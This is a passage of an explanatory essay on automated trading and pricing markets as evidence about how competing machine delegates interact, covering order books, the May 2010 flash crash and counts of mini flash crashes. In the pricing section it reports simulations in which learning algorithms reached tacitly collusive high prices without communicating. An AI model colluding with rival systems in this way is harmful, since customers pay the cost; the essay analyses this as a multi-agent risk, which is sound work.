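# Interacting trading algorithms as evidence on the stability of competition between machines

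## What automated markets are and why they are used as evidence about rival machines

An automated market is a market in which computer programs choose most of the orders or prices, while people design, switch on and supervise the programs. Stock, futures and currency exchanges have worked this way for about two decades, and many online shops and fuel stations now do too. Every program acts for an owner who wants something that other owners also want, such as a cheap share or a customer. These markets are therefore the largest record of machines competing on behalf of rivals, and researchers have begun to use it as evidence about contests that firms and states are only starting to hand over to machines. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, draws on markets repeatedly and lists trading and advice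 to military commanders among the jobs that AI agents already do. In what follows, a *delegate* is a program that pursues the goal its owner (a firm or a state) gave it, against the delegates of other owners.

Trading algorithms are programs that decide when, how much and at what price to buy or sell an asset. The *algorithmic trading* entry from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives a legal definition taken from European law. The program must itself determine some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention, so software that merely forwards orders to an exchange does not count. Many trading algorithms carry out routine tasks. For example, an investor who plans to hold shares for years will often buy them through an execution algorithm, which splits a large order into small pieces and spreads them across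 trading platforms so that faster traders cannot detect the order and profit from it. The Edinburgh finance professor Gbenga Ibikunle describes this practice as commonplace in International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026).

### The order book

Most of the evidence about crashes comes from exchanges that match buyers with sellers through an order book, the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell, with their prices and quantities. More than half of the world's financial markets used one when Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, surveyed the research. Traders call a standing offer to buy a bid. Suppose that the book for some share holds three bids and three offers to sell:

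| | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | 50.60 | 300 |
| Offer to sell | 50.20 | 200 |
| Offer to sell | 50.10 | 100 |
| Bid | 50.00 | 100 |
| Bid | 49.90 | 200 |
| Bid | 49.50 | 300 |

A trader can add a line to this list and wait, or send a market order, which trades at once against the orders already there, best price first. When a market order to sell 400 shares arrives, the first 100 sell at 50.00, the next 200 at 49.90 and the last 100 at 49.50, for an average of 49.825. The best remaining bid is 49.50, 1% lower than before, and the gap between the best bid and the best offer has widened from 0.10 to 0.60, although nothing about the company has changed. A second order to sell 200 shares would leave no bids.

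Central order books handled 27% of British share trading by value in October 2026, according to the regulator's figures reported by Jakubowski (2026) in *FCA*. The rest takes place in private venues, in auctions or directly between two parties, but some of those trades take their prices from the order book. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, cites a 2019 review by the EU's markets regulator of periodic auctions, which collect orders for a short interval and clear them together. Traders had pegged 99.9% of the orders in these auctions to prices set elsewhere. A failure in the order book can therefore affect many trades made outside it.

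### Market makers, fast traders and liquidity

The bid at 50.00 and the offer at 50.10 may well belong to the same firm. A market maker is a trader who keeps standing offers to buy and sell and earns the difference, here ten cents on each share bought and resold. Gould and colleagues describe two risks that this difference compensates for: the market maker may end up holding shares it does not want, and it may be dealing with somebody who knows more about their value. When either risk grows, the natural response is to cancel the offers or move them further apart. Firms that register as market makers on American stock exchanges have obligations, but these vary, according to the New York Stock Exchange paper *Market Makers in Financial Markets*.

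By the late 2000s, according to Aldridge, high-frequency traders had taken over market making on most venues. These are firms whose algorithms act within milliseconds or less and hold positions briefly. The FCA defines a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* by three elements: equipment that cuts delay, such as a server housed beside the exchange's own; no human intervention in individual orders; and a high rate of orders, quotes or cancellations within the day. American law had no definition as of 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016). Estimates of how much these firms trade therefore vary. For 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013, the EU regulator's estimates ranged from 24% to 43% of turnover, depending on the method, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA* (2014).

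Market makers supply liquidity, which is how much one can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Gould and colleagues describe three components of liquidity, following the economist Albert Kyle. Tightness is the cost of buying and promptly reselling, which is ten cents a share at the start in the small book above. Depth is the size of order needed to move the price. In that book, a sale of more than 100 shares reaches the second bid. Resiliency is how fast the price recovers from a shock that carried no news. It can't be measured from a snapshot of the book because it depends on how quickly traders post new bids after the old ones have gone. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that trading algorithms had improved many measures of liquidity in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of stress worse.

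### How pricing algorithms differ

A pricing algorithm sets the price at which a firm sells its goods, and customers take that price or go elsewhere. A fuel station, for example, takes no bids from drivers, and it can't profit from a falling price as a trader can by selling first and buying back later. Its rivals are a few known sellers on the same roads, whereas a trading algorithm mostly trades with unidentified parties. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on groups in which people and machines interact, distinguish firms whose algorithms only advise a human pricing manager from firms whose algorithms set the price themselves. The main danger with pricing algorithms is that prices will settle too high and stay there, rather than collapse within minutes.

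Game theory explains how that can happen. Suppose two stations each choose a high or a low price every week. If both charge the high price, each earns 10, in thousands of euros. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. If both charge the low price, each earns 6. In any single week, a station earns more by charging the low price whatever its rival does. It earns 15 instead of 10 if the rival's price is high, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival's price is low. Both therefore charge the low price, even though both would prefer 10 to 6. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither station can gain by changing its own price alone. The price or profit at this one-period equilibrium is called the competitive level.

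A repeated game is the same game played repeatedly by the same parties, who can base each choice on what the others did before. Suppose each station charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and the low price ever after. A station that undercuts gains 5 in the first week (15 instead of 10) and loses 4 in every later week (6 instead of 10), so it is behind by the third week. Let δ be the weight an owner gives to next week's profit relative to this week's. Undercutting brings no net gain when 4δ/(1 − δ) is at least 5, which means δ is at least 5/9. The high price is then an equilibrium of the repeated game, even though nobody has proposed or signed an agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion, and Tsvetkova and colleagues cite simulations in which learning algorithms arrived at such prices without communicating.

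### Two meanings of "stable"

The word "stable" has one meaning for the share price and another for the two fuel stations.

A system is dynamically stable if small shocks die out. After the sale of 400 shares, new bids may arrive near 50.00 within seconds, which ends the shock. But if many programs treat a falling price as a reason to sell, each cent of decline may set off sales that push the price down by a further *r* cents. An initial fall of one cent then grows to 1 + *r* + *r*² + … cents. The total is two cents if *r* is 0.5 and ten cents if *r* is 0.9. Once *r* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the fall continues until the programs change their behaviour, buyers with other motives step in, or trading stops. A feedback cascade is a run of automatic reactions like this, in which each reaction triggers more in the same direction. Hammond and colleagues treat the American stock market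 crash of May 2010 as one of the best-known cases among machines, though they accept later findings that fast trading algorithms contributed to the fall but did not cause it.

A system is strategically stable if no party gains by breaking the prevailing restraint. The two stations are stable at the high price as long as δ is at least 5/9. The same definition applies if the restraint is a limit on missiles or a habit of not firing first.

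Neither kind of stability implies the other. Two navies may have nothing to gain from a war and still operate automatic defences that would fire at a stray radar echo. A market may absorb every shock within seconds while its sellers undercut one another at each opportunity. Crashes are evidence about the first kind and collusion about the second, so averaging the two records to conclude that competition between machines is moderately safe would be a mistake. Quick reactions can strengthen the second kind and weaken the first. If a rival matches a price cut within a minute, the undercutter gets only a minute of extra profit, which makes the cut less tempting. But when programs respond to one another's sales within milliseconds, people have no time to interrupt them, and Hammond and colleagues regard this speed as the distinguishing feature of flash crashes.

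Strategic stability is not always welcome. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a failure because it is cooperation where the public is better off with competition, as in a market. The same mutual restraint between two armed states could be what everyone hopes for.

### From markets to other rivalries

Markets are used as evidence about rival machines because trading algorithms have pursued the goals their owners gave them and still produced a result that no owner chose. Even if every machine obeys its owner, the result may be unacceptable, and the same could happen in other rivalries. AI researchers call a system "aligned" if it acts according to the values and preferences of whoever it serves. Hammond and colleagues hold that alignment is not enough, since even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can together cause a disaster. Market algorithms are a natural test of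 this claim because, as Tsvetkova and colleagues note, their designers typically build them to benefit the owner without regard for other traders or the stability of the market.

Automated markets provide a counterexample to the claim that nothing can go wrong as long as every machine does what its owner wants. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, but it does not show how often things will go wrong or how badly. A program may also follow its instructions exactly and still do something its owner would have stopped at once, so a crash that starts this way is partly evidence about machines that fail to do what their owners want. With high prices, the doubt is whether the outcome was unwanted. A crash loses money for many of the owners, whereas tacit collusion earns them money at their customers' expense, so they may be content with the result even though they never agreed on it.

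People panicked and colluded in markets long before computers traded, so automated markets are evidence about machines only where machines behave differently from people. One such difference, according to Tsvetkova and colleagues, is that high-frequency trading algorithms' actions are more correlated than those of human traders, because most of the algorithms react similarly to the same public information.

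The rules of the market matter as well. In a 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, which Aldridge recounts, programs that bid at random, subject only to a ban on trading at a loss, allocated goods almost as efficiently as human traders did. Without the ban, they did not. Aldridge concludes that a market's structure matters more than the sophistication of its traders. If that is right, the record of automated markets will remain somewhat useful as language models replace simpler programs. That change is still at an early stage. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) mapped 185 studies, of which 80 tested a system that issued trades and had those trades evaluated. But if market structure matters this much, the record would also partly reflect the rules of exchanges, which other rivalries do not share.

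The inference therefore applies to another rivalry only as far as that rivalry resembles a market. Four respects matter most, and one is incentives. A market maker can stop trading for an afternoon when conditions look bad, but a state cannot leave its region. Tacit collusion also needs a joint gain, like the stations' 10 instead of 6, and there is none in a contest where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Hammond and colleagues think such contests are fairly rare in reality.

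Information matters because rivals can punish a breach only if they notice it. Traders can watch the order book in real time, and a fuel station displays its price on a sign, but a weapons programme may stay hidden for years. The evidence on collusion applies less well where rivals can hide their actions. The evidence on cascades may apply just as well, since machines can react to a false signal as readily as to a true one.

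Reversibility mainly affects how much lasting damage an interaction does. A share price that falls for no good reason can recover within minutes, and the firms involved are usually still in business the next day and can study what happened. If automatic weapons fired on each other in the same pattern of reactions, the deaths could not be reversed, and there might be little opportunity to learn from a second case.

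Markets differ most from relations between states in having an outside authority. An exchange can halt trading when prices move too far, and regulators can fine a firm or change the rules for everyone. Most sudden falls in the record soon reversed partly because of what exchanges and regulators did, so it would be unsafe to expect the same recoveries where nobody has the power to stop the machines on both sides.

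## How trading algorithms turned one large sale into a crash in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, futures on the main American share index fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and regained the loss over the next ten. Some individual shares briefly sold for a penny. The flash crash, as it became known, is unusually well documented because the futures exchange records which accounts bought and sold in every trade. That September, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published joint findings. The findings, now part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, trace the crash to one large automatic sale in a market already short of buyers. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall that sale explains.

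### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. For every point the index rises, the buyer of a contract gains $50 and the seller loses $50. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can therefore sell E-minis as insurance, which is quicker than selling the shares. A contract was worth about $55,000 on the day of the crash. All E-minis trade in one order book at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where no firm is required to keep offering to buy or sell.

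Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis (CNNMoney, 2010), and bids had been disappearing since the morning. Berman (2010) reported in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about the SEC's part of the inquiry, that bids in the whole book fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. (all times for this day are Eastern). Few traders could have noticed, because the exchange publishes only the ten price levels on either side of the last trade, and the bids closest to the current price held steady for most of the day. The gap between the best bid and the best offer also stayed narrow, even while prices were dropping fast.

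At 2:32 a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. The program was an execution algorithm. Its sales target each minute was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly it completed the sale.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), found that about 99 contracts a second changed hands on average over the three days before the crash. At that pace, the program would have sold roughly 530 contracts a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes to finish. With twice the volume it would still have needed 70 minutes, but it finished in 19.

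The first buyers were high-frequency traders and other market makers, investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who buy something at a lower price in one market and sell its equivalent at a higher price in another. The market makers had limited capacity to hold contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They classed accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little as intermediaries, and the 16 most active of those as high-frequency traders. The intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, or 8% of the fund group's order, on any of the four days studied. As prices fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought.

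Shortly before 2:45, high-frequency traders therefore sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought a few minutes earlier, which put them in competition with the selling program for the same few buyers. By the CFTC and SEC staffs' count, they then traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. By 2:45:28, the bids in the entire order book came to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's total. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then.

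### The volume loop

A rule that ties sales to volume makes sense if higher volume means the market can absorb more. But volume also rises when traders resell the same contracts over and over. In that case, it doesn't show how many people want to own them. In the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kirilenko's co-author Kyle calls this rapid resale a "hot potato" effect. Kyle argues that it inflated the volume, which sped up the 9% program, and that the faster selling probably pushed the price down further.

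A small calculation with invented numbers shows when such a loop would settle down and when it would run away. Suppose traders resell each contract that the program sells *m* times within the minute, and that unrelated trading adds 10,000 contracts a minute. If the program sells *S* contracts this minute, total volume is (1 + *m*)*S* + 10,000. Next minute it sells 9% of that:

next minute's sales = 0.09(1 + *m*) × *S* + 900

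The multiplier 0.09(1 + *m*) is the gain of the loop. It has the same role as *r* had in the earlier example of a falling price, with the same threshold at 1. With five resales the gain is 0.54, and with eleven it is 1.08. If the program starts by selling 900 contracts, its sales develop as follows:

| Minute | Five resales (gain 0.54) | Eleven resales (gain 1.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
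| 2 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 1,867 | 5,280 |
| 6 | 1,908 | 6,602 |
| Later | settles near 1,957 | grows until the order runs out |

The loop stops settling at just above ten resales. Even the loop that settles does some harm, because the program levels off at about twice the 989 contracts a minute it would sell with no resales.

The known totals don't show whether the real loop ran away. If the program kept to its 9%, its 35,000 contracts imply that the whole market traded about 30,000 a minute between 2:32 and 2:45, five times the average of the preceding days. On a busy afternoon, a loop with a gain below 1 could have produced that figure, and so could a loop that was growing. The ratio of 135 to 1 is not an estimate of *m*, because it covers only 14 seconds and includes trades that had nothing to do with the fund group. The calculation does show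 that a loop can run away without an error in anybody's code. One program sells in proportion to volume, the others get rid of their holdings quickly, and each rule is reasonable for its owner.

### From futures to shares

Arbitrageurs spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. When the E-mini became cheap relative to the 500 companies' shares, they bought it and at once sold either those shares or SPY, a fund that holds them and trades on a stock exchange. This is normally useful, because it lets a seller of futures reach people who want to buy shares. On 6 May it also meant that an order to sell futures put pressure on share prices.

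The worst share prices came after 2:45, when the E-mini was already recovering. To find out why, SEC staff spent the summer interviewing market makers, high-frequency traders, brokers and fund managers. Traders said they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast, though Berman had expected to hear mostly about technical quirks of the exchanges. Some had hit their own limits on losses or positions. Many couldn't tell whether the prices on their systems were real or the result of a data fault, which would have prevented them from trading, and they weren't sure they wanted to trade even if the prices were real.

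Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, had no bad news that day to explain the fall in its share price. Its shares were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next. Berman pointed out that $25 million would have bought all the shares traded in that minute at the 23% discount, and that nobody in the market had offered it. The shares rose by over 25% within the next five minutes.

Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which turn into orders to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. With so few bids left, these orders traded at whatever price remained. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme ones. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell nearly 1,000 points, a loss CNNMoney put at $1 trillion of market value. By 3:08 most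 prices had returned to near their earlier levels.

In this second stage, each trader who stopped trading left fewer orders in the order book, so the next sale moved the price further and gave others more reason to stop. Some withdrawals were automatic and others were a person's decision. Most were prudent for the trader, because one who keeps bidding while everyone else leaves will probably end up with the losses.

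### The dispute over causes

The joint findings treat the large sale as the main cause of the crash, though not the only one. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) summed them up as "no one culprit", citing a nervous market, few buyers, and then one firm's program. This account is open to objection because the order made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and the program sold half its contracts after 2:45, while the price was rising. Berman replied that the inquiry had looked for the order's effect on other traders, which took several minutes to build up, and did not expect each sale to coincide with a drop in price. That is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test.

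Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, had behaved differently during it. Second by second, they compared changes in the holdings of each group of traders with changes in price over that second and the twenty before it, first for 3 to 5 May and then for the minutes of falling prices on 6 May. The relationship clearly changed for ordinary market makers, but only one of the many coefficients clearly changed for high-frequency traders. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so the test might have missed a modest change. Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about cause and effect based on this test.

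High-frequency traders' usual behaviour could still do harm. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for 34% of the selling that hit standing bids, but for 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the best bid dropped. They regularly took the last bids at a price just before it fell, and they did much the same on 6 May. Kyle concludes in his slides that high-frequency traders dampened the fall at first by buying and worsened it later by selling, but that their holdings were too small for them to have caused or prevented the crash.

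The finding also covers only the E-mini. Berman reported that 17 high-frequency firms in the share market moved from neutral to net selling in the 15 minutes before 2:45, roughly in line with everyone else, and traded far less afterward. High-frequency firms may therefore have kept to their routine in the E-mini while pulling back from shares.

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen present what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between the E-mini and other markets broke down. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrageurs normally buy from a large seller in one market and quickly resell in others, so the seller in effect reaches buyers everywhere. When arbitrageurs stop doing this, the seller reaches only local buyers. On this account, the size of the order explains much less of the fall, because the same order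 would have found many more buyers if arbitrage had been working.

Menkveld and Yueshen's main evidence is that prices of the same thing drifted apart across trading venues just before the crash. The shares whose prices drifted apart first also crashed first, according to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. This order fits their explanation, but arbitrageurs could also have left because they saw the danger coming, in which case the breakdown was partly a symptom of that danger. Menkveld and Yueshen did settle a smaller dispute. The data company Nanex had argued that the fund group never sent orders that would trade at once against standing bids, but they found that half of its orders were of that kind.

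This account and the joint findings, in which arbitrage spread the fall to shares, can both be right if they describe different minutes of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that a group of traders that included arbitrageurs absorbed most of the 34,000-contract imbalance, so arbitrage was evidently working for part of the fall, and it could have failed near the bottom. The American government later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel.

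All of these accounts can explain the fall in the E-mini even if every program followed its owner's instructions. But the fund group set no price or time limit on its program, and surely would have set one if it had foreseen the afternoon's events. The crash is therefore partly evidence about one careless instruction. It is also evidence about interaction, because the instruction became dangerous only through other traders' volume and their withdrawals from the market.

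### Treasuries, sterling and European shares

Sudden falls and rises later occurred in other markets. If the volume loop is a general hazard of automated trading, it should have reappeared in them. Official inquiries found that liquidity had shrunk in the 2014 and 2016 episodes, and attributed the 2022 episode to a mistaken order. None identified a loop between a seller's program and the market's volume.

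On 15 October 2014, the price of American government bonds rose sharply and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. Eastern time. The yield on the ten-year bond, which moves opposite to its price, fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded. The yield's range for the whole day was 0.37 points. Only three days since 1998 had a larger range, and each had major policy news. The only notable news on 15 October was a slightly weak retail sales report, released an hour before the price moved. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), written with staff from four other agencies, names no single cause.

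Some features resemble those of 2010. The amount on offer in the order books had shrunk dramatically in the hour before. Banks that deal in bonds widened the gap between their bids and offers, and for a time made almost no offers to sell in part of the market. Fast trading firms kept their gap narrow but offered smaller amounts. Volume set records, yet traders' net positions barely changed during the twelve minutes, which would fit with traders often passing positions to one another. A noticeable share of trades had the same firm on both sides, although this also happened on other days. But the staff found no large order that had caused the move, so there is no known counterpart to the 9% program that the high volume could have sped up. The price also came back without a halt in trading.

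The pound's fall on 7 October 2016 was larger, at about 9% against the dollar. It happened just after midnight in London. The fall and recovery took a few minutes, according to *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* in The Irish Times. A working group at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, investigated. Its report, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), attributed the fall to several factors, chiefly the quiet hour and what it called "mechanistic amplifiers".

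These amplifiers form a feedback cascade through price. A bank that has sold insurance against a fall in the pound owes more as the pound drops, and it commonly sells pounds to cover itself, which lowers the price again. Stop-loss orders add to the selling in the same way. In *Market Functioning* (2017), Chris Salmon of the Bank of England noted that both human and automated traders withdrew when the moves surprised them, so machines alone don't explain the lack of buyers. Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash* describes a later study by Bank of England staff, which found a very large number of mostly small trades and that the last drops were abnormal. That would fit a market whose buyers had largely gone, in which small sales move the price a long way.

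The fall in European shares on 2 May 2022 began with a typing error. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered that figure in the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling, and the trader overrode those that could be overridden. Other controls blocked part of the order, and $189 billion went to an execution algorithm. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The trader cancelled the rest of the order 14 minutes after placing it.

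By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. The fund group's program sold a similar amount, $1.9 billion of futures, before the pause in 2010, and the falls in price were similar. Britain was on holiday that morning, which may have left fewer buyers than usual. The algorithm's target was the day's volume-weighted average price, and its orders were scheduled in slices over the rest of the day. If it kept to a schedule fixed in advance, resales by other traders would not have sped up its selling the way they could in 2010. The FCA blamed the input error and Citigroup's weak controls, and fined the firm £27.8 million. The Bank of England also named the trader's mistake as the immediate cause. This is the weakest of the four episodes as evidence about rival machines, because a single firm's mistaken order is enough to explain the selling.

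## How common sudden price jumps are and what the counts can prove

The crashes of 2010, 2014, 2016 and 2022 are well documented because they were large enough for regulators to investigate. Four large cases can't show how often automated markets go wrong, so researchers have also searched trading records for much smaller jumps, most of which affected one share for less than a second or two. An extreme price event is a large price move, up or down, that happens within seconds or less and often reverses.

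The best-known count uses records from Nanex, the data company that disputed part of the official account of the 2010 crash. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) counted a fall if the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and dropped by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. They counted rises using the same conditions in reverse. They found 18,520 events between 3 January 2006 and 3 February 2011. In one, shares in the computer maker Super Micro rose 26% in 25 milliseconds.

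Johnson and colleagues describe this as more than one event per trading day. Johnson and Zhao put the average at about ten per day in *Brave new world*, a review for the British government. The period had about 1,280 trading days, so the average was about 14.

That is a rate for the whole market. The risk to somebody who holds one stock depends on the rate per stock-day (one stock trading for one day), but Johnson and colleagues don't state how many stocks they searched. The average stock had an event every 69 trading days if they searched 1,000 stocks, or every 346 if they searched 5,000.

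Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) give a firmer figure in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. They applied almost the same definition to 478 large American companies in 2007 and 2008 and found 5,529 events in roughly 241,000 stock-days, or one per share about every 44 trading days. The rate varied widely between companies. Morgan Stanley's shares had 717 events, more than one a day, while the average maker of household staples had three in two years.

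### The claim of a machine-only market

Johnson and colleagues claim that the shortest events belong to a different kind of market, in which only machines set prices. Their evidence is the distribution of event sizes. For events longer than a second, it fitted a power law, meaning that doubling the size always makes an event rarer by the same factor. The fit broke down once they included falls shorter than about 650 milliseconds or rises shorter than about 950. Because a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate, they infer that people no longer influence the price in events shorter than this.

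The break is weaker evidence than it looks. A statistical test rejects a curve more easily when it has more data, and events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000. The good fit above one second may partly reflect the small number of events there, although Johnson and Zhao also report that average size rises abruptly at about the same point. More fundamentally, an event's duration measures how quickly the trades took place, which can differ from how quickly anyone reacted. Someone can think for an hour about selling, and the exchange's computer will still match the order within milliseconds.

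The proposed cause is crowding. In the model, *N* traders watch the same record of the last *m* price moves, and each uses whichever of its few strategies has done best lately. There are 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies, or 16 when *m* = 3. Programs that must act within milliseconds can use only a short record, so *m* is small and the traders outnumber the strategies. Many then follow the same strategy and buy or sell together. With *m* = 3, the model's formula gives a typical imbalance between buying and selling of at least 23 orders for 160 traders and at least 230 for 1,600. If the traders acted independently, ten times as many would raise the imbalance only about threefold, because most of their orders would cancel out.

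In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release, Johnson calls such a group a "cyber mob" and suggests that the idea may also apply to cyber-warfare. Nanex's records don't identify the traders, so nobody can check whether many programs acted together in any given event. Without that check, the 18,520 events aren't direct evidence about rival machines in general. Johnson and colleagues accept that data on who traded may be needed to rule out other explanations.

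### How one order can meet the definition

A single order can produce ten price changes in a row, so a run of changes need not reflect separate decisions. An American rule meant to protect investors bars an exchange from carrying out a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but it covers only the best price at each exchange, not the orders behind it. A trader in a hurry can therefore use an intermarket sweep order, which takes the best-priced orders on the other exchanges and immediately trades the rest on one chosen exchange, even at worse prices.

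Suppose exchange A has bids for 100 shares at $20.00 and at every two-cent step down to $19.80. Exchange B has bids for 100 shares at $20.00 and for 2,000 at $19.99. A trader sends a sweep that sells 100 shares on B and 1,100 on A. The order on A uses up all eleven bids, so the price there ticks down ten times and falls by 1% within milliseconds. This meets Nanex's definition of an extreme price event. But one seller's decision caused the fall, no other program reacted, and buyers on B still wanted 2,000 shares at $19.99.

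In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) looked for this pattern in 5,140 events from four turbulent months, September to November 2008 and May 2010. They attributed 68% to sweep orders and 5% to a similar effect of exchanges' automatic routing, and could not classify the rest. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and recovered immediately. The fall took 58 trades, and the last 57 were marked as part of a sweep order.

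Johnson and colleagues argued that regulation didn't cause the jumps, because sudden falls and rises were about equally common, whereas a rule such as a restriction on short selling works in one direction. Their argument doesn't rule out the order-protection rule as a cause, because that rule applies to both buyers and sellers.

Braun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. For each event they measured the largest single jump in the best bid or offer. This jump was at least 0.5% in 57% of falls and 60% of rises, and it met the 0.8% threshold by itself in 40% of falls and 45% of rises. They conclude that a single market order caused the largest part of the move in at least 60% of events, although the figure for falls was 57%. They inferred these orders from jumps in the quotes, but a jump can also occur because a trader cancelled the best bid. Their timestamps were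 accurate only to the second, but finer timestamps have not overturned the result. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the measurement with data from 2014 and 2021 and found jumps of at least 0.5% in 40% to 62% of events across all the years studied.

The depth of the order book matters too. In 2008 Goldman Sachs had 124 events and Apple had nine. Braun and colleagues found many empty price levels in Goldman's book and few in Apple's.

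A formula from 1988, well before high-frequency trading, shows why the price then tends to recover. Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020), in *The drift burst hypothesis*, take it from the economists Sanford Grossman and Merton Miller. Market makers who absorb a sudden order expect a return of

μ/σ = *s*γσ*P*₀ / (1 + *M*)

where μ is the expected return, σ the risk of a price move, *s* the size of the order, γ the market makers' dislike of risk, *P*₀ the initial price and *M* the number of market makers competing for the order. If 15 of 19 market makers leave, the divisor drops from 20 to 5, and the same order has to offer those who remain four times the return. The price falls far enough to provide it and later climbs back, since the value of the asset hasn't changed. Nothing in the formula requires the market makers to be machines.

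None of this rules out algorithms as a cause. An algorithm may have sent the single large order, and Golub and colleagues suspect high-frequency traders because ordinary investors can't send sweep orders. Algorithms may also have emptied the order book beforehand. In 38% of the events that Golub and colleagues studied, no one traded against the best publicly displayed quote, apparently because its owner had already cancelled it. Henrichs and colleagues found that the gap between the best bid and the best offer usually widened before an event began. They argue that thin order books explain most events regardless of who is trading, but their data don't identify traders either.

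A single order in one share also can't explain some events. Braun and colleagues counted eight falls in the shares of six energy companies within one second, at 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008. A common piece of news or a similar strategy could explain these falls. About 9% of the seconds with any event had more than one.

### Counts under other definitions

The newest counts, by Henrichs and colleagues, cover 100 heavily traded American shares in each of two years. With the time limit set at two seconds, as Braun and colleagues had it, the three samples compare as follows:

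| Count | Shares | Period | Events | One event per share every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | 478 | 2007–2008 | 5,529 | 44 trading days |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 | 2014 | 585 | 43 trading days |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 | 2021 | 1,564 | 16 trading days |

The rate in the calm year of 2014 was about the same as during the financial crisis, although the counts cover different shares and the later ones include trading before and after normal hours. Much of the rise in 2021 came from one day. Under the stricter limit of 1.5 seconds, 444 of that year's 1,461 events were in American Airlines on 28 January, when traders who had bet on a fall in the share had to buy it back as it rose (a short squeeze). Without those 444, the average share had an event every 25 trading days instead of every 17.

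Every five seconds, Christensen and colleagues estimate how steadily the price is moving in one direction and divide that by how much it is fluctuating. A very high ratio marks what they call a drift burst. Because they don't use a fixed threshold for the size of the move, a 1% fall may count in a quiet market but not in a volatile one. In heavily traded futures on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, they found more than 1,000 drift bursts, roughly one a week. Most moved the price by 0.25% to 2%, and about two thirds partly or fully reversed. According to *Mini Flash Crashes*, a review by Laly and Petitjean (2019), Bellia and colleagues used the same method and found 65 crashes in 37 French shares during 2013, or one per share about every seven months.

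Some definitions fix the number of events in advance. Laly and Petitjean also describe a 2018 study by Brogaard and colleagues that found more than 45,000 extreme movements on the Nasdaq exchange in two years. According to Henrichs and colleagues, the study counted a movement as extreme if it was among the largest 0.1% of ten-second price changes. A normal trading day has 2,340 ten-second intervals, so this definition produces an average of about 2.3 events per stock per day, however calm or violent the market is. The sample is useful for studying what traders do during large moves, but its size can't be used to judge whether markets have become more dangerous.

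### The base-rate problem

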